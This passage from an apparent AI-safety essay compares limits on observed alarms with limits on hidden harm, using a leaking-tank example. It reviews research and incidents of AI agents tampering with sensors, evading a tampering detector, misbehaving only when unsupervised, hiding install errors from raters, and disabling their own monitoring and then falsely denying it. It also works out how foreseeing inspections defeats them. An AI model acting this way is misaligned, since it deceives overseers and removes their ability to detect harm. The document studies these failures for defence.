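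This worked because the unseen variable affected the lights. The soil in $M_1$ affects no sensor, so a preference for simpler models counts against including it. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability, and the soil takes 20 bits to describe, $M_3$ starts out about a million times more probable than $M_1$.

Simplicity might not favour the direct translator over the human simulator either. If the predictor's concepts are close to ours, translating them may be easy. But a predictor whose data often includes people at work may already contain a good model of how they make judgements, and a human simulator could just use that model.

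Designers can also build in what they already know. For instance, they could require every model to conserve matter, so that liquid leaving the tank has to go somewhere. This would rule out a version of $M_2$ in which the liquid vanishes, but not one in which it flows into a basin. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing whether a learned model gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed, or having experts audit the whole model. This is probably the best answer for the soil, because people have dug up the ground around many other leaking tanks. But it relies on this tank being like those, and an agent may be looking for plans that nobody has tried at any tank.

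### Can people and machines share concepts?

Wentworth gives some reason to hope that different models will contain the same concepts. Trees share a pattern, so examining one tree reveals something about others. An alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could discover the same pattern because it is useful for prediction. If so, a designer could find the concept of a tree in the model instead of having to create it.

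Some evidence suggests that trained models contain useful knowledge of this kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work showing that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. It also cites a method that finds, without labelled answers, directions in a model's internal activity that track whether statements are true.

But a designer can know that a concept exists in a model without knowing which part of the model represents it. A search for "contaminated" might find "an inspector would report contamination" instead, since the two nearly always go together in the training data. And the argument from usefulness doesn't apply to a condition that doesn't help predict any observation the model will ever receive.

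*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use a model's knowledge by varying the quality of its evaluators. During training, the language model receives a rating of its evaluator's reliability, from poor to good. In use, it is asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator. For the tank, the evaluators might range from someone who glances at the gauge to someone who checks the floor and digs up the soil. A model trained with all of them could learn that better evaluators come closer to the truth, and extend that pattern to the ideal evaluator.

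This gives training some cases where the truth differs from an ordinary judge's opinion, which the vault example lacked. It still doesn't determine what the model will do in cases too hard for the best judge in the training data. An "ideal evaluator" might be one who knows the truth, or just one who works like that judge and can be fooled in the same ways.

### Separating what is true from what someone wrote

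Yoshua Bengio and colleagues take a different approach with *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI trained to imitate people can't be trusted to tell the truth, because what people write can be false. It links this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because people want to know whether X is true, but a system that predicts only the text in its data learns whether someone would say X.

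*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops this into a training method. Before training, the method rewrites a document that claims X as a statement that a certain source asserted X, which is true even if X is false. It then requires "X is true" to be one of the hidden variables that may explain the assertion, alongside others such as the author's motives. This gives the designer a variable labelled in ordinary language instead of an unlabelled list of numbers.

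One fact can explain what many sources say, and this helps the system to estimate whether the fact holds. Suppose three workers each write that the tank isn't spilling. Each would write this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, and the system starts with even odds. If the workers checked independently, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.1^3} \approx 0.999.$$

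If all three copied the same gauge reading, their notes count as one piece of evidence and the probability is only 0.9. If the gauge was frozen, the notes provide no evidence. An imitator would learn only that people write "the tank isn't spilling" in these circumstances, while a system that looks for causes can try to infer why they wrote it.

The method depends on the variable labelled "X is true" tracking the truth. When everyone shares the same mistake, "people believe X" explains what they write better than "X is true", and training might attach the "X is true" label to the variable for what people believe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* deals with this by assuming conditions under which training favours a factual explanation over imitation. Under its assumptions, the system's probabilities approach those that Bayes' rule would give. It is much less certain whether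 real training data and networks satisfy these assumptions.

Even the correct Bayesian answer may not be very informative. If nothing anyone has written or measured depends on whether this patch of soil is contaminated, the answer depends on the prior, as it did with $M_1$ and $M_2$. But an answer of 50% is still useful, because a 5% limit would then reject the plan. A human simulator might have confidently reported that the soil was fine.

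### What an agent must know to reach hidden goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, asks what an agent must know if it is good at reaching goals about the hidden state. The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. It requires that, for every goal in a large family, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, with $\delta < 1/2$. It implies that an outsider can work out the probabilities that govern the hidden state just by giving the agent goals and watching its first action for each.

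Suppose that opening the valve over clean soil contaminates it with probability $p$, and that the soil can be cleaned afterwards. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- Press a green button first, then open the valve over clean soil 20 times and contaminate it at most $k$ times.
- Press a red button first, then open the valve over clean soil 20 times and contaminate it more than $k$ times.

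A capable agent presses the button that gives it the better chance, which is red when $k$ is small and green when $k$ is large. It switches at a value of $k$ close to $20p$. In Cifuentes's illustration, $p$ is 0.35 and $\delta$ is 0.2. The agent last prefers red at $k = 6$, which gives an estimate of $6/20 = 0.30$, although an agent this good might also have switched one step earlier or later. With $n$ openings instead of 20, the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

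This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After pressing the button, the agent can act at random, and it will eventually open the valve over clean soil often enough. It may reach the goal without knowing that it has. It only has to decide which button to press, and for that it needs to know roughly how large $p$ is. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to reach the goal quickly. If the goals concern observations instead of hidden states, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden probabilities. For example, it has nothing to learn if every state looks the same.

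This supports the case for hidden-state goals, because an agent that is good at them must know the hidden state's dynamics. But the theorem doesn't show how an agent could become that good. Kosoy's agent with two valves could never learn from its own experience which one led to the basin. An agent that can't observe the soil is in the same position, so its designers would have to supply the knowledge.

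The theorem also assumes that the agent understands the labels "clean" and "contaminated" in the outsider's goals as the outsider does. To confirm this, someone would have to check whether the agent reaches its goals, which means looking at the soil.

### Comparing the two kinds of constraint

Suppose the designer applies both 5% limits to the tank, and that the agent's model of the level and the gauge is accurate. Only its treatment of the soil varies:

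| The agent's model of the soil | Plans that pass the limit on alarms | Plans that pass the limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the correct label | Repair, freeze, drain | Repair |
| Wrongly shows the drain leading to a basin | Repair, freeze, drain | Repair, drain |
| Leaves out the soil, which then counts as clean | Repair, freeze, drain | Repair, drain |
| Correct, but with "clean" and "contaminated" swapped | Repair, freeze, drain | Drain |

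The limit on harm excludes freezing the gauge in every row, because the agent's model of the level and the gauge is accurate in all of them. This is a considerable advantage over the limit on alarms. However, the limit on harm excludes draining only when both the model and the label are correct. When the labels are swapped, it is worse than the limit on alarms, because it forbids the repair and permits only draining.

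The limit on alarms doesn't depend on the soil, so it gives the same result in every row and can't express the harm. But an operator can check the predictions behind it against the gauge every day. A hidden-state constraint can express the harm, but it needs a correct model and a correct label, and gauge readings can't confirm either of them for the soil. Confirming them requires sampling the soil at this tank or at a sufficiently similar one.

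## What happens when trained systems are judged by what is observed?

The comparison between a limit on alarms and a limit on harm assumed an agent that already knew what every plan would lead to. A system that learns by trial and error may never discover the frozen gauge, or may discover it and do little else. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in toy worlds, language models and robots, and OpenAI has reported related behaviour in its own systems. Most of the experiments reward a system for good observations instead of limiting its predicted ones, so they are better evidence about what systems learn to exploit than about the 5% rule. The robot experiments come closest to testing that rule.

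### Early experiments: a bucket and a pair of blocks

The oldest of these experiments used agents that are primitive by present standards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small worlds of at most 10 by 10 squares. In each world, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In the tomato-watering world, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps on the square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and it sees every tomato as watered. The hidden score counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

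"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a test of sensor tampering in which an agent is rewarded for tomatoes that look watered. The agent can water them, or it can step onto a square containing a bucket, which makes them all look watered. The test is a simple version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning methods on it for a million steps per run. Both learned to use the bucket, collecting high rewards while scoring poorly on a hidden measure of how many tomatoes were actually watered.

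Neither agent had any evidence that using the bucket was wrong. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot tell the bucket from a sprinkler that waters everything at once. The result shows that training on appearances can produce a policy that maximises appearances, but not that the agents represented the difference between wet tomatoes and a bucket, let alone that they intended to deceive anyone.

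Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead stores the reward as the distance between two simulated blocks, which the agent can push or carry away. Moving one block falsifies the next reward, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback shown by the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

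| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards from a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards stored in the blocks, minus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent in the second row had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to protect the feedback, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The gap between 78% and 6% is therefore good evidence of an incentive, but it provides no evidence about intention.

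The third row is the most worrying for anyone hoping to add a second gauge. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector suspected tampering. This agent eventually learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The detector was accurate on the behaviour in its training data, but the penalty pushed the agent towards other behaviour, much as the cheapest permitted plan took the tank's gauge outside its tested range.

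The last row of the table is decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, asks an evaluator about the second, and learns only from the evaluator's answer. Suppose that collecting an apple deserves an approval of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing a block adds 100 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, pushing scores 100 and collecting scores 1. If it instead uses decoupled approval and pushes a block half the time, feedback on collecting averages 51 and feedback on pushing averages 50, so the agent learns to collect apples.

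Uesato and colleagues prove that this method works when tampering shifts the feedback on every question by the same amount. It wouldn't work against tampering that raised approval only for bad actions. The evaluator also has to judge an action's long-term value, and in the experiment a network trained on secure rewards did this. An evaluator who didn't know where the tank's drain led would still approve of opening the valve, so the method does not help with unobserved damage.

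### The gridworlds again, with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and tested four language models from 2025 on them. The prompts described the grid and the available actions but left out the goal, the reward rules and anything about safety. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. In the tomato world, the highest possible scores were roughly 55 for the visible reward and 15 for the hidden measure.

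| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Çağatan and Zhao read the large gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with use of the bucket. This is weaker evidence than the 2017 result. None of these models had settled under the bucket, since a model that stayed there would have collected close to 55. A model that didn't know the goal might also have stepped on that square by chance. In a boat race gridworld, telling one model the goal raised its hidden score from about -9 to 22, where the best possible was about 45, so not knowing the goal may also explain some of the failures in the tomato world.

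Another of the gridworlds tests whether an agent does damage when it is unobserved. The agent can take a shortcut to the goal by crossing a yellow tile. It loses 30 points for crossing if a supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when. The hidden score deducts 30 points for crossing whether or not the supervisor is present.

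Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in this world. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, without the gap that appeared afterward. After training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained for less time to save money, reached about 40 and 25. The gap is about 15 points in both cases. An agent that took the shortcut in every unsupervised episode would lose 15 points on average, because it would lose 30 points in half the episodes. A visible reward of 40 is about the maximum, so the larger model had probably learned to go around the tile when the supervisor was present.

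Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, longer histories, finer feedback on individual steps and a bonus for varied behaviour, but none fixed the problem. It is hard to see how exploration could have helped with the short cut. The policy with the highest visible reward crosses the tile whenever the supervisor is away, so an agent that explored everything would learn that policy. Similarly, no amount of practice against the gauge would discourage an agent from draining the overflow.

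### Human raters who see only part of what happens

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the system to score well on the reward model. The raters' choices depend on what they observe, and the system may have access to far more information than they do.

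Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this process rewards. Let $s$ be everything that happens in one run and $G(s)$ its true value to the rater. The rater sees only $O(s)$, and believes with probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ that the run was really $s'$. The value that the rater sees in the run is then

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

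Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true value of a policy's runs and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for their average value in the rater's eyes. With enough comparisons, and if each run always looks the same to the rater, standard training favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a run, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and let $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ be the same for underestimates. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

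- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy raises $\bar{E}^+$ and also raises $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy lowers $\bar{E}^-$ but also lowers $J$. It corrects the rater's underestimates at the expense of the work.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training picks a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that isn't truly optimal, compared with a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ that training would not pick. The argument is short:

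1. For any policy, the rater's average error is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$.
2. The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than $\pi^*$ and a lower $J$, so its average error is larger.
3. Either $\bar{E}^+$ is therefore higher under $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which makes it deceptive inflation, or $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, which makes it overjustification.

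The main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages in the log the user reads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth -5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth -9 because it is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0. If the log contains no message, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try.

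| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | -1.5 | 2.55 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | -0.9 |

Training on this user's ratings favours hiding errors, which is the worst of the three options. If the user suspected a hidden failure more than about 56% of the time, the incentive would disappear, because a log with no error message would then look worse to them than one with an error message.

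Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the assistant can produce a long log that the user would rather not read. If the user takes the absence of a message to mean that the assistant did nothing, training favours producing the log, which is a case of overjustification. Training can favour skipping the installation if the user instead assumes that it succeeded.

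Lang and colleagues checked the theory with simulated raters. In the first example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second it did so in all but four cases. They then compared standard training with a version given the rater's exact beliefs in four settings. Standard training never learned the best policy, while the informed version learned it in three settings, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs can be insufficient, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so no one can tell from the ratings whether the user values those two cases differently.

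The hidden errors are a form of sensor tampering in which the log is the sensor. The definitions involve only the rater's errors and the two averages, so they don't require the assistant to intend anything. The experiments used no real people or large language models, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often commercial systems act on it.

### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide information

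*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant can hide observations from a person without having bad goals. In the paper's model, the person and the assistant want exactly the same thing, but only the person knows at first what that is, and each sees only part of the world. An action by the assistant *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person strictly more information. One signal carries strictly more information than another if someone could produce the second by scrambling the first, but couldn't do the reverse.

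Emmons and colleagues find that even a perfect assistant can have three reasons to interfere.

An assistant may withhold an observation because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. Suppose an operator must choose between two pumps and reads a data sheet for each. The assistant has learned that one pump leaks, but it can't send messages. If it withholds that pump's data sheet, and the operator understands why, the operator will choose the other pump. The action by itself removes information, but as part of a policy that the operator understands, it tells the operator that the pump leaks, which is more useful than the data sheet. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of by each action.

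The assistant may also hide something to learn what the person wants. If the person chooses whatever gives them the best immediate result, the assistant can learn their preferences by changing what they see and watching what they choose. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide things if the person can tell it their preferences or plays the game optimally.

The last reason is that people make mistakes. In a common model of human error, a person picks the better of two options with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is how much better it appears. Suppose that one repair is better than another by 1 in half of all cases and by 7 in the rest. A fully informed person picks the worse repair about 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, or about 13% overall. A person who knows only that the repair is better by 4 on average picks the worse one about 2% of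 the time. Withholding the details reduces the average loss from mistakes from about 0.14 to 0.07, so an assistant that shares the person's goals would withhold them.

If a person knows the assistant's policy, their beliefs can stay well calibrated even when the assistant interferes with what they observe, though they will be less certain. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception. In practice, operators seldom know the policy, and one who finds a covered gauge can't tell from the cover alone whether the assistant meant well. Emmons and colleagues studied ideal assistants in simple games, so their results don't show that any existing assistant hides things for good reasons.

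### Recognising tampering, or judging by the state instead

If a system may tamper with measurements, one response is to train a detector. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger and colleagues, presents four text datasets for this purpose. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and a language model can predict the measurements accurately. The task is to separate real successes from tampering among the examples in which every measurement looks good. This is a small practical version of eliciting latent knowledge. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement.

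The benchmark tests recognition under fairly easy conditions, because the researchers inserted the tampering themselves and no system was searching for tampering that the detector would miss. The REALab agent learned to get past its detector, which suggests that accuracy on a fixed dataset may not last once a system trains against the detector.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that changes what the agent learns from. It takes up Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like a mother's concern for people. The agent acts in a small artificial world where people sometimes ask for water, and it must serve them within two steps. It receives a reward of 3 for serving someone clean water and, in the hardest trials, 60 for doing its own work. A learned measure of how acceptable each action is for other people limits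 what the agent may do, however large its own reward.

Balogh then adds an action called "hide", which earns the same reward as the agent's fast way of working and delays help for anyone waiting. In one variant, hiding makes the report of what happened always read "fine". In the other, the person waiting vanishes from view one step before the deadline, and nobody records the failure to help them. Both are sensor tampering, and the second also turns the missed request into unobserved damage.

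Two agents were trained in the same way, except that their measures of acceptability learned from different things. The agent whose measure learned from the reports hid on almost every step, and someone was waiting in about half of those steps. Its real rate of harm was 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable minimum of 0.012, while the reported rate was zero. In the variant with vanishing requests, missed requests that nobody observed accounted for 0.240 of the real harm.

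The other agent judged each action by how it changed the state of the person asking. It caused only unavoidable harm and never hid when doing so would hurt someone. No rule mentioned hiding, but its rules already counted a request that disappeared without relief as a failure to help. It made no difference whether the agents learned about hiding before or after their other training.

This is the clearest experimental contrast between judging reports and judging states, but the setup favored the agent that judged states. Balogh supplied the definition of harm and a correct model of the ordinary actions, and the world was small enough to calculate everything exactly. Hiding a request also left a trace, because the request had been there a moment before. Balogh notes that an agent able to fake the relief would escape this check. A tank with a false "repaired" signal would pose the same problem.

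### Robots and hazards that the camera doesn't show

Robots with learned models are the closest physical counterpart to the tank rule. A *latent safety filter* compresses camera images into a list of numbers, predicts how an action would change those numbers, and overrides the action if the prediction looks dangerous. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such filters on a robot arm in two kitchen tasks where an ordinary camera misses damage or its causes. The robot does not tamper with anything in either task.

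In one task, the robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax must not get hotter than 72°C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature. Kim and colleagues trained one filter on ordinary images and another on both ordinary and infrared images. The labels for dangerous cases came from an infrared camera for both filters, so even the first had some information about the hidden state during training. Over 20 trials each, the filter trained with infrared images always lifted the pan in time, while the one trained only on ordinary images failed to in 85% of trials.

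A simple accuracy test would have given little warning of this. A classifier that used ordinary images was right about whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time, compared with 97% for one that used infrared. But most of the examples were safe, and when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, the figures were 63% and 98%. Even when the weaker filter intervened, its emergency policy left the pan on the hotplate because it had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

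Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter that received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones too. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Ordinary images still gave little information about the temperature, so the filter compensated for its uncertainty by acting earlier than it needed to, and the temperatures at which it acted varied more. It had learned which actions make overheating less likely. A designer could likewise train a system to predict samples of the tank's soil, even if nobody will sample the soil after training.

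In the other task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether one is coming. Using the camera alone, the model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill in over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made that mistake once in 50 trials.

Here the remedy was to lower the limit. Kim and colleagues chose each filter's limit from 50 recorded spills so that it should let through about 12% of such movements. The limit came out at a predicted 2% chance of a spill for the camera alone and 24% with touch. Both filters then let the robot spill rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. They differed when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless:

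| Sensors | Spills allowed, full bottle | Harmless pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Because the camera-only filter could hardly distinguish the two bottles, it stopped nearly everything. The equivalence proof predicts this tradeoff, since a constraint that can't distinguish safe policies from harmful ones must either allow some of the harm or forbid much of what is safe. The 12% target also assumes that new cases resemble the recorded ones, which would no longer hold if a planner searched for movements with a low predicted risk.

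A filter can also miss a hazard that the camera shows, because the compressed version of the image may leave it out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a study from November 2026, examines this problem using an obstacle in a robot's camera image. It compares compressions trained for planning, for safety alone, and for both jointly. With limits set so that all three filters missed the same share of hazards, the filter that used the safety compression refused about half as many safe actions as the others, except at one of the limits tested, where the three were equal. Better compression can preserve what the camera saw, but it can't supply a temperature or a patch of soil that the camera never showed.

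### Incidents at OpenAI

Evidence from AI products and the companies that build them is closer to practice but harder to interpret, because nobody designed the incidents as experiments. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported two incidents in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents later falsely denied having done so.

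Weakening a monitor is a kind of sensor tampering, since it changes what the overseers can observe without making the agent's work safer. The false denial affected a second source of information the overseers might have used instead. If OpenAI had judged these agents only by the absence of warnings, weaker monitoring could have made them look better.

The cases don't establish why the agents did it. OpenAI suggested the agents might have been harmlessly overpersistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. A false denial could be an attempt to conceal something or an error in the agent's account of its own actions. Two incidents are also too few to show how common the behaviour is, and the incidents a company discovers may differ from those it doesn't.

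## When is a constraint on observations good enough?

Agents that weaken their own monitoring are a reason to distrust monitors, but operators still need observations. The best defence of observation-only constraints starts from the fact that the engineers learned everything they know about the tank's hidden state, including where the drain leads, from observations. If the tank rule fails, a defender can blame its reliance on a single gauge and recommend observing more. Operators could still check the rule's forecasts every day with more observations included, which is its main advantage over a hidden-state constraint.

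How well this defence works depends on whether any harmful policy leads to the same observations as a safe one. Nobody can check every policy at a real plant, but designers can change the plant to make such a match less likely.

### Changing the tank so that the rule works

Designers can ensure that the harm is always detectable early enough to act. Suppose the tank stands in a concrete basin with a float switch at the bottom. Every pipe out of the tank empties into the basin, which takes two days to fill. Any overflow then trips the switch two days before liquid can reach the soil, so the overflow is diagnosable in time. A limit on how often the switch is likely to trip excludes both draining the tank and doing nothing.

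The trace has to appear under every policy available to the agent. If the agent can hold the float down, an overflow won't trip the switch, so designers also need to keep the agent away from the sensors. They might lock the gauge in a cabinet with its own power supply and a direct line to the control room, and let the agent control only the pump and the valves. The agent then can't freeze the gauge, but it may still be able to cause a false reading with foam or influence the person who reads the gauge. Locking up the gauge also doesn't stop the agent from draining liquid into the soil.

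The rule can also work if the available policies are few and known. Suppose the agent must choose one of three pump speeds and keep to it for a month. Engineers run the pump at each speed for a month and then dig up the soil. The two slower speeds are safe. The fastest forces liquid out through a cracked joint and also makes the level surge, which sets off the alarm on 12% of days. The 5% rule therefore allows the two safe speeds and rules out the harmful one, even though the alarm does not respond to the leak.

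This condition is hard to meet. If the agent may change the speed every day, there are $3^{30}$ possible schedules for a month, or about 200 trillion, and the engineers have tested three. A sceptic could add that engineers who had tested every policy could simply ban the fast speed and would not need a rule about the alarm. The rule is still useful if the plant changes, for example because the pump wears out, but only if the change affects the alarm.

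### Inspections that the agent cannot foresee

If nobody can install a permanent sensor in the soil, an inspector can take samples. Suppose the inspector visits with a probability of 5% each day, regardless of what happened on other days. Contamination persists once it occurs, and a sample always reveals it. The chance that it goes unnoticed for 60 days is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046,$$

or about 4.6%. This takes an average of only three visits.

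Suppose the agent can predict a share $f$ of the visits, perhaps because it can read the inspector's calendar. It cleans the soil before each predicted visit and contaminates it again afterwards. Only the other visits can expose it, so the chance of missing the contamination becomes $(1 - 0.05(1-f))^{60}$.

| Share of visits the agent foresees | Chance of missing the contamination for 60 days |
|---|---|
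| None | 4.6% |
| Half | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 74% |
| All | 100% |

Foresight doesn't help an agent that can't clean up in time. If cleaning takes a week and the agent gets a day's notice, the figure stays at 4.6%. But an agent that cleans up quickly may not need foresight. If it contaminates the soil for five days and then cleans it, the chance that no visit falls in those five days is $0.95^5$, or about 77%.

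Regular visits are sometimes better than random ones. An inspector who comes every twentieth day makes the same number of visits on average and is certain to find persistent contamination within 20 days, which random visits can't guarantee. But an agent that knows the schedule can contaminate the soil just after one visit and clean it before the next, so the inspector will never find anything.

Unpredictable visits strengthen a constraint on predictions more than they help the inspector. Suppose the inspector has a 5% chance of visiting on any given day, and a plan passes only if the predicted chance of a dirty sample over the next 60 days is at most 5%. If the agent foresees no visits, draining the overflow now carries a predicted chance of about 95%. Even if the agent foresees nine visits in ten, the chance is 26%, which is still too high to pass. The agent would have to foresee more than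 98% of the visits to get below 5%. Repairing the tank passes, because even if clean soil gives a dirty sample 1% of the time, the chance of a false result over the 60 days is only about 3%. The forecast has to run well past the end of the plan, because contamination on the plan's last day has only a 5% chance of coinciding with a visit.

The inspector also has to be independent of the agent. Random visits achieve little if the inspector drills where the agent suggests or sends samples to a laboratory the agent runs. The buried flushing system would have the same effect as the agent foreseeing every visit.

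### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests. To be sold in the United States, a car had to pass laboratory tests in which it ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. The software monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, it turned the emission controls fully on, and the cars met the limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

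In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They had fitted the cars with portable instruments and driven them around California for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road.

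Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems were to blame and recalled cars for a software update, but the update made little difference. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the emissions at up to 40 times the limit. The cheating software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

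A week after announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions typical of normal driving, without disclosing the new tests in advance. The European Union had been preparing a road test for years and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first, a car could emit on the road 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, and this multiple later fell to 1.43.

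Regulators had assumed that a laboratory result held on the road without measuring anything there, which Chang's version of operationalism warns against. But the case also supports observation-only constraints, because the remedy was another limit on measured exhaust, under conditions the software could not easily recognise as a test. It helped that everyone already knew which gas to look for and that the researchers could attach an instrument to the tailpipe. The same road tests would have missed a pollutant that nobody had thought to measure.

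### Measuring the same thing in several ways

The road tests worked by measuring the same gas under different conditions. In 1956 the psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen described a general version of this strategy, called *converging operations*, which means choosing experiments that together rule out rival explanations of a result. For example, when experimenters flash words on a screen very briefly, people take longer to report vulgar words than neutral ones. They may find the vulgar words harder to see, or they may just be reluctant to say them. Repeating the experiment would not settle the question, because both explanations predict the same result. Instead, the experimenter can ask people to say a neutral word when they see a vulgar one, and vice versa. If the delay then goes with the word they say, reluctance explains it.

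The strategy is especially useful when subjects can't describe what they perceive. *Converging operations revisited* (Proffitt and Bertenthal, 1990) discusses it as a way to study perception in infants.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a systematic check on psychological tests. A score depends partly on the trait the test is meant to measure and partly on the method, such as a questionnaire or a rating by classmates. To separate the two, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Different measures of one trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, ideally even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

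Published tests seldom met this standard. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected how children rate each other more than they reflected courtesy. Engineers could run a similar check on the tank by measuring its level and temperature, each with an electronic sensor and by hand. If the two electronic readings rise and fall together while the two hand measurements don't, the engineers should suspect the wiring.

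Campbell and Fiske, unlike Bridgman, wanted researchers to find at least two operations for each concept and to make them as different as possible. They argued that nobody can distinguish a trait from the peculiarities of the method used to measure it when there is only one method. The 5% rule has this weakness when it relies on a single gauge.

### When agreement between sensors is evidence

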